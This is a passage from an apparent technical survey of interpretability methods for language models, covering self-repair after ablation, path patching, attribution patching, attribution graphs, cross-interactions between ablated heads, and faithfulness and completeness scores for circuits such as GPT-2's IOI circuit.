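The account also explains why the Gemma neuron rises to +1.1 at a dose of −1. At that dose, the core carries the signal for the wrong verdict, so a direction that always pushes against the core pushes towards the right one. The rise is therefore not evidence that the neuron is a backup with its own copy of the answer. A direction with independent support for the verdict would be above zero at a dose of 0, but a straight line between the neuron's two readings passes through about −0.5 there.

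However, "fixed opposition" covers more than erasure. Suppose a head contributes nothing in the unmodified run and 2 once the core's signal is gone. An intercept of 2 and a slope of −2 fit it exactly, since $2 - 2 = 0$ at a dose of 1. Ahmad and colleagues would call this head a counterweight, while Wang and colleagues would call it a backup head. It has no net opposing effect in the unmodified run, and it takes over part of the work once the signal is gone. Several of the Llama directions started near zero and became supporters in this way. The law rules out an abrupt switch but allows a gradual backup.

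The amount of compensation was also small. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the later directions restored 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention had destroyed, compared with 11% to 27% in the versions without instruction tuning. McGrath and colleagues' 70% comes from a different model, task and size of component, and Ahmad and colleagues did not test whether a straight line also fits the growth of a whole attention layer. Their study is an October 2026 preprint from Lexsi Labs, a company's research lab, and its main results concern one task at a single answer position. The study gives researchers good reason to vary the strength of an intervention, but its tests are too narrow to support its claim to have explained self-repair in general.

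### Why 30% and 4.5% do not conflict

The studies also report very different figures for the role of normalisation. Rushing and Nanda estimate about 30%. Ahmad and colleagues say normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response they audited, and present this as an answer to the earlier finding. The two percentages have different numerators and different denominators.

Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens where the ablated head's direct effect was highest and, for each one, divided the repair due to normalisation by that effect. They set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100%, then averaged. The averages were around 30% across many layers of six models. Without those limits, they ran to thousands of percent in either direction. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate. In places they describe it as 30% of self-repair,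 but their calculation gives a share of the direct effect. In the worked example above, normalisation restored 58% of the head's direct effect but accounted for all of the self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of the change in a later direction's contribution could come from rescaling that contribution. In Gemma, on false statements at a dose of −1, the scale ratio was 1.08. The layer-38 neuron's contribution went from −0.715 to +0.613, a change of 1.33. Rescaling could account for at most $0.08 \times 0.715 = 0.057$, or about 4% of the change. It also couldn't have turned a negative contribution into a positive one, because the ratio is always positive. They made these measurements on 50 pairs in each of three models, leaving out Mistral.

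Both results can hold in a single run. With a logit of 15 and a scale ratio of 1.02, normalisation restores 0.29 of the 0.5 that ablating a head removes. Suppose a later neuron also goes from −0.5 to 0. Rescaling alone would have taken it to −0.51, a change 2% as large and in the opposite direction. The 30% figure includes the rescaling of everything else in the logit, which the 4.5% figure leaves out because Ahmad and colleagues obtain a direction's contribution by comparing two runs with the same dose. The audit is good evidence that counterweights are not an artefact of normalisation, but no evidence against Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

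### Why networks repair themselves

No one removes components from a language model in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would make a model able to compensate for losing one. Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, and they regard this as disproving the suggestion. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary for the effect, but dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.

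They conjecture that training itself may act like dropout. If updates occasionally break a component, a network that can tolerate such failures would have an advantage. They do not test this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer reduces the error in a provisional next-word prediction held in the residual stream, so several heads in different layers can make the same correction. The first head to make it also leaves a signal that it has been made. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal never appears and a later head makes the correction instead. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the network always operates.

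Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence fits the hypothesis. When they added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into the head's own input, its direct effect fell, and adding more reduced it further, as if the head wrote less when its output was already present. When they gave the backup name movers of the IOI circuit the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. But other heads became stronger when they received their own output. Ablating previous-token or induction heads doesn't appear to trigger any self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda describe that observation as anecdotal. Erasure also fits the hypothesis if lowering an exaggerated logit counts as reducing an error. But the hypothesis then allows a later head to repeat a component's work and a later neuron to undo it, so it makes few predictions that could fail.

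Self-repair may arise partly because ablation puts the network in states that no input would produce, where training never shaped its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but changed their minds after finding that normalisation, which has no repair function, offset part of the loss. They suspect that further examples of self-repair will also turn out to be side effects.

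Ahmad and colleagues found the same later directions responding in versions of the models from before instruction tuning, so the compensation must arise during initial training. They do not explain why training would produce neurons that push against a correct answer, and the reason is still unclear. McGrath and colleagues raised the possibility that erasure recalibrates the model's predictions across a wider range of words, which they could not detect because their measure covered only the top word.

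### Interpreting a small total effect

If ablating a component barely changes the output, the network can produce nearly the same output on those prompts without the component's usual value. This is the right evidence for deciding whether the component can be removed, but it doesn't show what the component does in an unmodified run, because several quite different mechanisms can produce the same result.

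| Arrangement | Component's direct contribution | Later components, unmodified run | Later components, after ablation | Does the component affect the unmodified output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | None | No response to it | No change | No |
| Erased | Large | Cancel it | Stop cancelling | Little, on balance |
| Backed up | Large | Add little | Replace it | Yes |
| Rescaled | Moderate | Any | No change, but the scale shrinks | Yes |

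When later components erase a component's output, its small total effect is a fair summary of its net influence, and its large direct effect is misleading. The reverse is true for a component with a backup. So neither measure gives a component's true importance in every case, and comparing the two shows only that compensation has occurred. Distinguishing erasure from a backup requires measuring what the later components contribute in the unmodified run. Repeating the intervention at several intermediate strengths can then show whether a backup takes over gradually or all at once.

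The average total effect may also be near zero because opposite effects on different tokens offset each other. Repair varies so much between tokens that an ablation may worsen the prediction on some and improve it on others. Plotting the effect for each token would reveal this, as it did for the heads in Pythia-410M.

The practical risk from self-repair depends on what a researcher wants to learn. Rushing and Nanda point out that a search for circuits only has to decide which components belong. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their effects seldom excludes them. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be missed, particularly if the network compensates for some of them more than others. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect while trying to automate such a search, using each ablation to decide what to ablate next. They warn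 that a ranking by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer, and that the network may compensate best for the components it relies on most.

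## Intervening on one path: path patching and frozen components

Comparing a component's total and direct effects shows that later components responded, but not which of them passed the effect on. To identify those components, Wang and colleagues developed path patching for their study of the IOI task. With this method, a researcher changes what one component sends to a chosen receiver and keeps the other routes at their original values.

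### The procedure in four runs

The sender is an attention head, and the receiver is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query at the current position with a key at each position up to that point. It then copies information, in the form of values, from the positions it attends to. Patching queries or keys tests whether the sender influences where a later head attends, and patching values tests whether it influences what that head copies.

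1. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
2. Do the same on the clean prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted output. Freeze every other head at its clean output, but let the MLPs and normalisation recompute. Record the value that each receiver would take in this altered run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal and the receivers set to the recorded values. Let everything after them recompute.

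The change in logit difference from the clean run to the last run measures the importance of the route. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Without the freezing in step 3, the change in the sender's output could reach the receiver through a third head.

In the earlier example network with heads A and B, taking the output as the receiver gives A's direct effect, a fall of 2 in $y$. Taking B as the receiver gives the indirect effect, a fall of 1.

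Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the model's output. They first patched the paths from each head to the final residual stream. Patching three heads lowered the logit difference most, and they called these name movers. Patching two others raised it, and they called these negative name movers. Next they patched paths into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified the duplicate token and induction heads, and patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

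At each step, the researchers had to choose which inputs to test. They did not trace the name movers' keys, for instance, because the indirect object comes early in the sentence and its keys probably carry little information about the task. That is a reasonable guess, but it means that some of the paths missing from the circuit were never patched.

Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values but appear to oppose it through those heads' keys. Ordinary patching replaces a duplicate token head's whole output, so it would measure only the net effect.

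### What counts as direct

In step 3, Wang and colleagues freeze heads but not MLPs, so any effect that passes from the sender through an MLP to the receiver counts as part of the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues' definition would count it as indirect because it holds every other component fixed.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, a later MLP responds to it by adding 1, and a later head responds to it by adding 0.5. On the corrupted prompt, all three contribute 0. Setting the first head's contribution to 0 has a direct effect of −2 if the researcher freezes all other components, and −3 if only the other heads are frozen. With nothing frozen, the total effect is −3.5. Both −2 and −3 are correct direct effects, but for different sets of mediators.

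In the IOI circuit, an arrow from one head to another means that no third head carries the influence, but one or more MLPs may transform it on the way. GPT-2 small can't do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are ablated, so some of these arrows may stand for several steps of computation.

### Mediation and amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to tell apart two arrangements of three components. In mediation, A affects the output C only through B. In amplification or calibration, A affects C directly, while B takes A's output as input and boosts or partly cancels A's effect.

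The table gives an example of each. Every contribution is 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the entries show how far the output falls when a researcher patches from that prompt.

| Patch | Mediation | B amplifies A | B partly cancels A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with everything free to respond | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A → output only | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A → B only | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Patching A alone gives 3 in every case. Path patching shows that A has no direct path to the output under mediation, and that B counteracts A's effect in the last column.

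Patching B alone would also separate these three cases, because A is B's only input. In a transformer, B would take in the outputs of many earlier components, and patching B would replace what it computed from all of them. A large effect from patching B would then not show how much of that effect came from A.

The drops in output from patching each route separately don't always add up to the drop from patching the component itself. Suppose A and B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, B copies A, and the output is their product. Patching either the direct route from A or the route through B lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two drops sum to 2, but patching A lowers it by only 1. If the output is instead the larger of the two values, patching either route alone has no effect, although patching A still lowers the output by 1. These are the AND and OR gates again,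 with routes instead of components as inputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda also return to their made-up network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Patching a word's embedding doesn't show whether the network needs "Peace" as input to the head, to the neuron or to both. Denoising two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, restores the answer. Noising preserves the answer only if those two paths and the path from the head to the neuron all stay clean. Denoising doesn't require patching this third path because it is recomputed from an input that is already clean.

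### Patching many paths at once

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from the prompt to the output. Instead of freezing components, they expand the network into a tree in which each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. Written out in full, the output is

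$$y = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In an ordinary run, all four copies of $x$ are the same prompt. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, a researcher sets $x_3$ to the corrupted prompt and leaves the other three clean. Every function then recomputes from its own inputs. The method handles the recanting witness described earlier by letting the layer $f_0$ appear twice with two different values. The result is a path-specific effect for one pair of prompts.

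They also reverse the logic of the test. Wang and colleagues corrupted a route they suspected of mattering and looked for a drop in performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt every path that a hypothesis calls unimportant and check that the output hardly changes. They report

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the claimed paths clean}}{\text{average change with no relevant path clean}}$$

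They applied this to induction, the tendency to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard account, a previous token head marks "athan" as following "N", and an induction head finds that mark and copies "athan". The test model had no MLPs and two layers of eight heads, including two induction heads in the second layer. A score of 0% means the hypothesis does no better than corrupting every path through those two heads.

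| Paths kept clean | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| The same tokens, through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Also the last few tokens, to match longer sequences | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let head 1.5 repeat earlier words in any context | 73.5% |

The standard account left out most of what these two heads did on ordinary web text. Some of what it missed was still induction, but based on more than one preceding token. Head 1.5 also tended to repeat names and other words regardless of what came before them. The experiment covers one small model, but it shows that finding a path that matters can leave most of a component's behaviour unexplained.

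Even a high score only means that the chosen paths are sufficient. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, several identical components decide the output by majority vote. Any set of paths that includes a majority of them gets a perfect score, although the omitted components have the same function.

Paths that cancel raise a similar problem. If $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$ on the prompts under study, corrupting either the direct path or the path through $f_0$ changes the output, but corrupting both changes almost nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that the pair is unimportant in this case, but only for those prompts. The two paths may not cancel on other prompts.

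### Opposite effects in gradient approximations

Patching one component at a time is too slow for large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients (rates of change). If $n$ is a component's clean value, $n'$ its corrupted value and $\mathcal{L}$ the output measure, then

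$$\hat{I} = (n' - n)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Two forward runs and one backward pass give estimates for every component. *Edge attribution patching* applies the same idea to connections between components, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version that integrates gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

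Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP\** that these estimates can miss important components when direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect is −0.95, so its total effect is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is $1 - 0.9975 = 0.0025$. This is one twentieth of the true value, so the component drops far down the ranking.

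Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer's output each time. This is equivalent to freezing the layer at its clean value. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the direct effect no longer has anything to cancel it. For a network with $L$ layers, the final score is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{I}_\ell|$$

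averaged over prompt pairs, where $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. In the example, let the network have 12 layers, with the component in layer 3 and the whole indirect route passing through layer 8. Blocking layer 3 gives 0, blocking layer 8 gives 1, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.0025. The score is $1.025/11 \approx 0.093$. That is nearly twice the true total effect, but the method only has to bring the component to the researcher's attention, and ordinary patching can then measure it.

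Limited evidence suggests that cancellation causes these errors. On one pair of prompts about cities and countries, Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop had most clearly rescued. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had a direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

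For attention heads, most of the improvement came from a separate correction, in which Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly before applying the approximation. Attention weights close to 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes, so the gradient misses the effect of a large change. GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair.

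### Attribution graphs

Path patching needs a separate experiment for each path. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the direct effects among all the active parts of a network on one prompt. They first replace the network's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that reproduces the MLPs' outputs from sparse features. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

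In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. For each prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoder's errors as fixed terms and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scale at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

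With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. If source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the combined weight of all its direct routes to target $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph shows the edges between features. The edges into a feature sum to the input that determines its activation, though researchers usually remove about nine tenths of the nodes before showing the graph. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to "DAG".

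The definition of a direct effect is almost the reverse of the one used for the IOI circuit:

| Study | What the researchers hold fixed | Routes that count as direct |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | All other components and the normalisation scale | Residual stream only |
| Wang and colleagues | All other heads | Residual stream and MLPs |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Other features, attention weights and the normalisation scale | Residual stream and attention heads |

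The choice of features also affects path length. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with features that each write to a single layer. The shorter paths are easier to follow, but the original network may use the extra steps.

Because the graph describes an approximation, Ameisen and colleagues checked it by intervening on the original model. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed, as expected from the graph, while the tens digit stayed the same. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain, since 6 plus 6 would end in 2.

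They also compared the graphs with the effects of ablation more systematically. They scored one feature's influence on another by adding up the strengths of all the paths between the two. Before adding, they took the absolute values of the edges or set negative edges to zero, so the score can't show when two paths cancel. The score's rank correlation with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which interventions will have large effects, but they don't replace the interventions.

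The frozen model departed further from the original with each layer after an intervention. One layer after it, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). In later layers, the direction of the change became gradually less accurate, but its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation is responsible, because it can't rescale the stream when its length changes.

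Freezing the attention weights also leaves out any effect a token has by changing where the model attends. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues think that it mainly affects attention. They also held the attention weights fixed when they checked the case studies by intervention, so those checks could not have revealed the missing effects. Researchers can now test the approach on other models with public weights, using a library that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*.

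### Costs of isolating a route

The number of routes grows much faster than the number of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Each receiving head has three inputs, so there are 28,512 routes to patch before counting token positions. There are $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, complete paths through the 12 layers, because at each layer a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. Working backwards from the output avoids testing most of these paths, but it can miss a behaviour that depends on many weak routes.

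Like ablation, path patching puts the network into states that no prompt would produce. In the final IOI run, a name mover's query reflects an S-inhibition head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names, while the rest of the network is influenced by that head's output on the prompt with Mary and John. Isolating a route requires this mixture. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce the problem by using the same corrupted prompt for every path they replace. If a component averages three copies of the same signal, replacing all three from one prompt gives a normal value, but replacing them from three different prompts gives an average that may not occur naturally.

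An effect measured with other components frozen doesn't show how the network would respond if they were free. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and repeated their path patching, the backup heads took over. Head 10.7, a negative name mover in the intact network, slightly favoured the right name after the removal. To study the information in the S-inhibition heads' outputs, they used ordinary activation patching instead, because later name movers respond to earlier ones and freezing them would have hidden that response.

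## Intervening on several components together

Researchers who patch one head or path at a time often use the scores to choose a set of heads to ablate together. The effect of ablating the set usually differs from the sum of the individual scores, because ablating one component changes how much the others matter.

### Single, pairwise and higher-order terms

Let $Y(A)$ be the output when the network runs on the clean prompt with component $A$ at its corrupted value, $Y(A,B)$ the output when $A$ and $B$ are both at their corrupted values, and $Y(\emptyset)$ the output of the clean run. Then

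$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(A,B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A,B)$$

$$xINT(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A,B) - Y(\emptyset)$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the last term the cross-interaction. Regrouping it gives its meaning:

$$xINT(A,B) = [Y(A) - Y(A,B)] - [Y(\emptyset) - Y(B)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of ablating B when A is already ablated, and the second is the effect of ablating B alone. The cross-interaction is therefore how much B's effect grows when A is ablated and, by symmetry, how much A's effect grows when B is ablated.

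Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference and the rest of the network adds 1. A backup head B adds nothing while A is intact, but adds 1.5 once A is ablated.

| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| A | 0 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |

The single drops sum to 0.5, but the joint drop is 2, so the cross-interaction is 1.5. In a chain, the sum of the single drops instead overestimates the joint drop. If A adds 2 to the output only through B, ablating either head lowers the output by 2, and so does ablating both. The single drops sum to 4, so the cross-interaction is −2.

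These signs are the opposite of those for INT, the interaction between one component and its bypass. For an OR gate, each input has an INT of −1, and the cross-interaction between the two inputs is 1. For an AND gate, each INT is 1 and the cross-interaction is −1.

For a set $C$ of any size, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} NIE(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} xINT(T)$$

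$$xINT(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R)$$

The alternating signs subtract the effects already attributed to smaller subsets of $T$. The higher-order terms matter when there are several backups. Suppose any one of three components is enough to keep the output at 1. Ablating one or two of them then leaves the output unchanged, while ablating all three lowers it by 1. Every single and pairwise term is zero, and the three-way term is 1. A researcher who tested every pair, but never ablated all three together, would conclude that none of the components mattered.

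Testing every subset is impractical for a circuit of realistic size. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs but about 67 million subsets of two or more heads.

### How the backup heads came to light

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers, since most classes of head in the IOI circuit had several members. They ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing each output with its average over prompts that mention three unrelated names. They took these averages separately for each sentence template, which preserved grammatical information. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

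They then repeated their path patching in the damaged network and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects. The cut-off was an effect of 2%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues themselves call this cut-off arbitrary. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers in the intact network. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mainly copied the subject.

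In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far these effects depart from a simple sum. They set the outputs of attention heads to zero on prompts from a single template, for which the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

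Ablating all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the drops from ablating each head alone, whereas the effects were roughly additive for random sets of the same size. Ablating either group while the other was intact did little damage (drops of 0.28 and 0.30), but ablating both caused a drop of 1.30. If we treat each group as one component, the interaction between the groups is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$.

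The backups were not the only heads that compensated. Gong and colleagues also report the direct contribution of each group of heads to the logit difference, before and after they ablated the name movers:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The other 133 heads compensated for about as much of the loss as the documented backups did. Gong and colleagues do not break down this change by head, but negative name mover 10.7 is probably responsible for much of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating 10.7 alone raised the logit difference by 1.25, but ablating it after the name movers lowered the difference by 0.27. GPT-2 small therefore seems to recover both because backups copy the right name more strongly and because a head that normally opposes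 that name stops doing so.

Setting all 11 components to zero left about half of the original logit difference, so even together they do not fully account for the behaviour.

### Chains, overlaps and harmful heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured cross-interactions elsewhere in the IOI circuit, pairing each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads that supply their information. All 36 pairs had negative cross-interactions, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Negative values are expected in a chain, because ablating an earlier head leaves a later one with less to pass on.

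When they paired the S-inhibition heads with the two negative name movers, all eight cross-interactions were positive. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halved the harm done by each negative name mover, moving the NIE of 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41. Moving a negative NIE towards zero increases it, so the positive interactions reflect reduced harm and don't imply that the heads substitute for each other. A cross-interaction can therefore be interpreted only alongside the single effects. Together, the two distinguish duplicate token heads from negative name movers, which INT alone could not do.

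MLPs interact in similar ways. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small continues a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 41. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that mean-ablating MLP 1 lowered performance by 0.374, MLP 2 by 0.517, and both together by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Resample ablation gave a similar interaction of 0.194. The two MLPs evidently do some of the same work. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had described the early MLPs mostly as a chain, but if they formed only a chain, every pair would have a negative cross-interaction.

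### What interactions do to faithfulness scores

To test whether a circuit is faithful, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This is a joint intervention on many components, so the result includes the effects of every interaction among them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the remaining 118. Across 1,000 prompt pairs, they replaced the heads' outputs at every position with their values from a prompt containing three unrelated names.

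| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the two groups is $3.68 - 4.75 - 1.44$, or −2.52 when computed from the unrounded values.

The other heads favour the correct name while the circuit is intact but the wrong name once it is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. If the intact logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, ablating the circuit would have lowered it to about −1.2, which clearly favours the wrong name, and ablating the other heads too would have brought it back to near zero.

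An ordinary faithfulness test includes only one of these situations, because it always leaves the circuit intact. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, a later paper with the same lead author, therefore add a measure called kill, the damage done by ablating the circuit itself. They divide both measures by the effect of ablating all candidate components. If $C$ is the circuit and $\bar{C}$ the rest, their definitions amount to

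$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{NIE(\bar{C})}{NIE(C \cup \bar{C})}, \qquad \text{kill} = \frac{NIE(C)}{NIE(C \cup \bar{C})}$$

Subtracting one from the other and substituting the two-group expansion gives

$$\text{kill} - \text{faithfulness} = -\frac{xINT(C,\bar{C})}{NIE(C \cup \bar{C})}$$

The two scores would be equal if the circuit and the rest of the network did not interact. For the IOI figures above, faithfulness is $1 - 1.44/3.68$, or 61%, and kill is $4.75/3.68$, or 129%. The 26 heads therefore leave out over a third of the behaviour by the first score and account for more than all of it by the second. Both scores are valid, but they measure different things, and they differ by the size of the interaction.

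Redundancy makes the scores differ in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. If a researcher finds only one, it gets a perfect faithfulness score because it works alone, but a kill score of zero because the model still works when that circuit is removed.

This happened in a milder form with the real IOI circuit. The full circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with no backup heads or negative name movers, and its logit difference was only 0.1 from the model's. By this measure, the simpler circuit appeared to be better even though it left out known mechanisms.

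For this reason, they proposed a further test, completeness. If the researcher ablates the same subset $K$ in both the circuit and the whole model, the two should still perform alike. With $F$ as the average logit difference and $M$ as the model, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example of parallel circuits, choosing $K$ to be the whole circuit that the researcher found exposes the problem, because removing $K$ leaves nothing in that circuit but the model still works. Ablating whole classes of heads also showed that the simpler IOI circuit was incomplete.

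The full circuit did well when $K$ was a random subset or a class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues built $K$ one head at a time to maximize the score, they found subsets that scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The published circuit therefore predicts how the model responds to some joint ablations but not others.

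Single ablations also cannot show whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts, because a backup may look unnecessary until its primary is removed. To test the minimality of the circuit, Wang and colleagues therefore searched for a set of other heads whose removal would make each head matter. Every head in the circuit passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

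### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues search for backups with a method called conditional co-ablation. It starts from a known primary set $S$ and ablates each remaining head $u$ once in the intact network and once with $S$ already ablated. It then ranks the heads by how much their effects grow when $S$ is ablated.

They measure the size of an effect over the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer. If ablation changes the logit of word $i$ by $v_i$, and $p_i$ is that word's probability in the intact model, the size is

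$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2\right]$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting $\bar{v}$ ignores any change that raises or lowers all logits equally. The weights give most importance to words that the model considers likely. The score for head $u$ is then

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{effect of } u \text{ after ablating } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{effect of } u \text{ in the intact model})$$

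Patching single components cannot detect an idle backup, and a simple construction shows that gradients taken in the intact network cannot either. Let $q$ be 1 if the primary set is working and 0 if it isn't, let $b$ be the activation of a backup, and let the relevant part of the output be

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

When $q = 1$, neither the backup nor a small change to it affects the output, because the output's slope with respect to the backup is $1 - q = 0$. An irrelevant component with the same activation would give the same results. When $q = 0$, the output equals $b$, so it depends only on the backup.

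Conditioning on the whole set also captures the higher-order terms. By the expansion above, the growth in $u$'s effect on any one logit is

$$\sum_{\emptyset \ne R \subseteq S} xINT(R \cup \{u\})$$

This includes every interaction between $u$ and the members of $S$, without measuring each one separately. In the example of three redundant components, ablating two first would reveal the effect of the third. For the three name movers and 141 other heads of GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts, in addition to the intact run. Measuring only the pairwise terms would take 567 runs.

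Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking would find the eight documented backups. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that uses only the intact network. Ranking heads by their effects after the ablation, without subtracting their original effects, scored 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effects before and after the ablation.

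Several controls support the claim that the method specifically finds backups for the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the best matches to the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in output and their depth in the network. When the 16 best matches replaced the name movers as the primary set, the average AUC was only about 0.40. All eight documented backups are in the last three layers, but restricting the comparison to those layers still gave an AUC of 0.909. Freezing the normalisation scale raised the AUC to 0.983, so normalisation doesn't explain the result.

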